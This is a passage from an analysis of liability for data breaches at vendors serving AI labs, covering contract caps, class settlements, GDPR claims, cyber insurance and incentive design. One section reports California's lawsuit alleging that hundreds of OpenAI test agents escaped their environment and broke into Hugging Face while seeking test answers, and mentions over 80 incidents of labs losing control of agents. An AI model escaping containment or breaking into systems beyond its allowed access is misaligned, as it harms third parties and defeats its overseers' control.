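Clorox's 2013 agreement with Cognizant capped damages and excluded consequential losses, which would normally include much of the lost revenue. But it made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the court relied on the alleged help-desk failures when it declined to dismiss the $380 million claim at an early stage. In March 2026 the judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit proceed, as Atkins reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026).

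The dismissed claim matters because proving deliberate wrongdoing is one of the surest ways to get past a liability cap. In the barbecue-sauce dispute, the California Supreme Court held that a company can't use a contract to limit its liability for willful injury. Clorox now depends more on the exceptions it negotiated in 2013. It still has to prove its allegations, and more than two and a half years passed between the attack and the ruling that let the case continue.

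Clorox's lawsuit would be a poor model for a lab suing over shared architecture. Giving a caller a password without checking who they are could plausibly count as gross negligence, and the calls were recorded. Keeping five customers' data in one database is much more ordinary, so a court probably wouldn't consider it gross negligence. A lab that wants to recover losses from it should have the contract explicitly require the vendor to keep customers' data separate, and remove the liability cap for breaches of that duty.

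If Clorox's account is accurate, the breach also seems more likely to have come from poor supervision than from a vendor saving money on security because its customer would bear the losses. If proper identity checks added two minutes to each of 100,000 calls a year, they would take about 3,300 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at $30 an hour. Even a vendor whose liability was capped at $10 million should spend that much if the checks reduced the yearly chance of a claim that large by one percentage point.

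### What breach victims receive

People whose records leak usually have much smaller individual claims than Clorox, so in the United States they sue as a group. Each of them may still get little, as in the proposed settlement with Conduent, which does back-office work for health plans and government programs. Most people in Conduent's files were there because their health plan had hired it. Like the people whose screens and documents end up at data vendors, they had little say in who held their records.

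Intruders had access to Conduent's servers from October 21, 2024, to January 13, 2025. The company took about 17 months after discovering them to confirm that the breach affected more than 62.2 million people, according to HIPAA Guide's *Conduent Business Services Confirms 2024 Data Breach Affected 62.2 Million Individuals*. An earlier count was 10.5 million.

In October 2026 Conduent agreed to pay $80 million, about $1.29 for each of 62 million people, without admitting fault. Levine (2026), in *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved*, reports that the lawyers would ask for up to 34% of the fund plus costs. If they received the full 34%, at most 85 cents a person would remain. The fund must also pay for a year of monitoring for everyone.

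The settlement divides the victims by how Conduent had stored their data. About 40 million people, whose records were in complex files that outsiders couldn't readily read, would receive credit monitoring. The other 22 million, whose records were readily accessible, would receive medical-data monitoring and could claim a share of any remaining cash. With $15 million remaining, each claimant would get about $14 if 5% of the group claimed and 68 cents if everyone did. Anyone in either group could also recover up to $3,500 of documented losses from fraud that the breach probably caused.

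On October 22 the judge declined to approve the deal without more information. He wanted to know how much the victims could have won at trial and how much cash they were giving up to get monitoring. He gave their lawyers until November 5 to respond. His questions are sensible because a year of monitoring may be worth very little to someone who already has it or never activates it.

One plaintiff in the Mercor lawsuits proposes to represent 40,000 people. If they settled for $1 to $5 each, they would get $40,000 to $200,000 in total. Mercor took in $200,000 of gross revenue about every hour and a half in the first half of 2026.

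The real figure could be much higher. Smaller groups with sensitive records often get more per person, and California law lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each if certain personal data leaks because a company lacked reasonable security. Even at $100 a person, 40,000 people would get $4 million. Suppose a vendor could remove a 5% yearly chance of a breach by spending $500,000 a year to store these people's passport scans separately. Lawsuits alone would justify the expense only if the vendor expected to pay at least $10 million after a breach, or $250 a person.

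### Compensation under the GDPR

European contractors can also claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles anyone harmed by a violation to compensation from the controller or processor responsible. The harm can be financial or non-financial, such as distress. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions.

If several companies took part in the same processing and share responsibility for the harm, a victim can recover the whole amount from any of them. That company can then reclaim the others' shares. A cap in the contract between a lab and a vendor doesn't reduce what either owes the victim. Suppose a lab and a vendor jointly decided to record contractors' screens, and the images leaked through failures by both. A contractor could collect full compensation from the lab, even if the vendor had gone bankrupt.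 But if the vendor alone decided to collect passport scans, the lab would probably owe nothing if those scans leaked.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that victims must show actual harm, not just a violation, to collect compensation. The harm doesn't have to be serious, and a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse the data can qualify. The company has to prove that its security was appropriate, which helps contractors who can't see its systems.

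The sums are still small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had scraped from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for mere loss of control over the data. Few people would hire a lawyer for that, so Article 82 is likely to matter mainly when an organization can bring many claims together. In its complaints against Scale, noyb asks data protection authorities to act, which won't by itself compensate workers.

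Article 82 also doesn't cover a lab's rubrics or plans, because these normally aren't personal data. It doesn't help a company whose systems an AI model breaks into either, except perhaps with claims from individuals whose records the model reached.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can sue without a contract. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The case concerns a lab's architecture rather than a vendor's, because the models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

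In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough protection and misled the public about its safeguards. He also makes a legal version of the externality argument, that people who use internet-connected systems should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

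OpenAI said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with such incidents. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other labs' models did break into real systems from Irregular's environment, but that is a weak defense if OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

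The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law, so the penalty for poor containment depends heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two entities would owe at most $400,000 in total. If it instead counted misleading statements to individual customers and found 100,000 violations, they would owe at most $500 million.

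California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and return money it improperly obtained. The civil penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any of these payments. If the order set minimum standards for isolation and monitoring, the court would in effect be approving the architecture on behalf of people who have no contract.

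Public enforcement over leaked records has not been especially expensive either. Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ* describes a settlement of up to $10 million between three states and companies involved in a 2023 breach. The breach affected 13.3 million people, so the settlement comes to at most about 75 cents a person.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents that broke into its systems were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, not data to sell, and that they accessed five customer datasets. The victims' losses may therefore be too small to support a large private claim, even though the same failure could have done much more damage. A government can seek an order based on that danger. A public interest group separately sued OpenAI in September, arguing that it is "responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark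 lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). No court is publicly known to have ruled on the merits of either suit.

### What insurance pays for

Cyber insurance can provide money that a young vendor doesn't have. A typical policy pays for investigators, legal advice, notices to victims, data recovery, and income lost while systems are down. It may also cover lawsuits by people whose records leaked and, where the law allows, some fines.

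Cyber insurance usually doesn't pay for the lost value of trade secrets, which is the loss labs fear most. Many policies also exclude amounts that a company owes only because it agreed to them in a contract. In 2016 a federal court in Arizona ruled that the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's couldn't recover about $1.9 million of charges from its cyber insurer after a theft of card numbers, partly because of such exclusions. A vendor could therefore promise each lab $20 million after a breach and show the labs a cyber policy that doesn't cover the promise. A lab needs to read the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate of insurance.

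The policy limit can also be too low. If a vendor with $10 million of cover owes five labs $20 million each after a breach, the insurance pays at most a tenth of the total. Legal fees often come out of the same limit, leaving less for the labs.

Insurers can demand better security before they sell a policy. They commonly ask whether a company requires a second proof of identity at login, keeps tested backups and installs updates promptly, and some scan its public systems for weaknesses. An insurer loses money after a breach, so it has a stronger reason to care about the answers than an auditor paid by the vendor. But these questions are mostly about keeping intruders out, so a lab could ask the insurer to check separately whether one credential opens several customers' files, and to charge less if it doesn't.

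A company that gives its insurer false answers can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two companies agreed to void the policy. The case gives other policyholders a good reason to be truthful, but voiding a policy also removes money that breach victims might have collected.

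Insurance can give a vendor even less reason to pay for separate systems if the premium doesn't depend on the design. In the example with five labs, the vendor loses $10 million for each exposed lab. Suppose insurance covers half of that, the clean-up, but not the rest, which is lost business. If the premium is the same for both designs, separation saves the vendor only 0.05 × 4 × $5 million, or $1 million a year instead of $2 million. A deductible, the part of each loss that the vendor pays itself, wouldn't help much, because the vendor would normally pay it once whether the intruder reached one lab or five.

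### When penalties backfire

Large penalties favor large vendors. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can accept a $20 million liability to each customer, while a startup may not survive one claim. If labs insist on such terms, some small vendors will leave the market, and more labs will share the vendors that remain. Large vendors are also better able to refuse these terms. A lab that can't find the same experts elsewhere may have to accept a liability cap of one year's fees.

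Penalties also discourage disclosure. Suppose a vendor with a shared system finds an intrusion that exposed five labs and owes each $20 million, or $100 million in total. If the labs have only a 50% chance of discovering the intrusion on their own, hiding it reduces the expected payment to $50 million. Halving the penalty for prompt disclosure would remove that advantage, but it would also weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent breaches. The vendor would then expect to pay $10 million per lab, so separating the labs' systems would save it only $4 million a year, less than the $6 million cost.

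A fixed charge for late warnings might work better than a discount on the whole penalty. The contract could require a warning within 24 hours of suspecting a stolen credential, and charge $100,000 for each further day. Such a clause would have given Fireworks a reason to warn Uber sooner, though the sum would have to be a defensible estimate of the cost of delay. Governments face a similar problem. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details from investigators, as Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), but Bonta also uses the company's admission of more than 80 incidents against it. Other labs may decide to record less. A much larger penalty for concealment than for an honest report would give them less reason to do so.

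A vendor that can't pay is the hardest case, because a larger penalty can even make it less willing to separate its systems. A larger penalty can also hurt the vendor's contractors. Suppose a vendor goes bankrupt with $60 million left, owing $20 million in penalties to each of five labs and $10 million to its contractors. If all the claims rank equally, everyone receives about 55 cents on the dollar, so the contractors get about $5.5 million. Without the penalties, the vendor could have paid them in full. A guarantee from a wealthier parent company would help, as would money that an outside bank holds for victims, but a young vendor may not be able to provide either.

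### Paying for verified separation

Labs could avoid several of these problems by paying extra for separate systems, with the money due only after the systems pass an independent test. In the five-lab example, a payment of $5 million a year leaves both sides better off. The vendor doesn't need a large balance sheet, because the labs can withhold the payment if the systems fail.

The vendor might still keep the shared system and try to fool the inspector, which would save it $4 million a year. If losing the $5 million payment is the only punishment, the inspector has to catch at least 80% of cheats. With a payment of $8 million, 50% would be enough, but the labs would be paying out all $8 million that separation saves them. If the vendor also risked losing the whole contract, the payment could be lower or the test less reliable.

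An 80% detection rate is hard to reach for something like staff diligence, which can change from day to day. It is more realistic for architecture, because an inspector can check who holds the keys and use a login from one project to try to open another customer's dummy files. Repeating the inspections unannounced would make it harder for the vendor to pass once and then merge the systems again.

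The payment also doesn't increase when the vendor reports an intrusion, so it gives the vendor no new reason to hide one. Labs already pay for security through the price of every contract, though they may object to paying a company to be careful. If the five labs split the $5 million equally, each would pay $1 million to reduce its expected losses by $1.6 million. For a lab that spends $5 million a year with the vendor, that would be a 20% price increase.

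Verified separation works less well for harms that don't fall on the labs, because labs would have no financial reason to pay extra to protect contractors' passports or to seal a test environment whose failures mostly hurt strangers. Making labs liable to those people could give them a reason. A modest liability might be enough, because the lab has more money than the vendor and can require the same inspector to test the identity store or the sandbox's internet connection.
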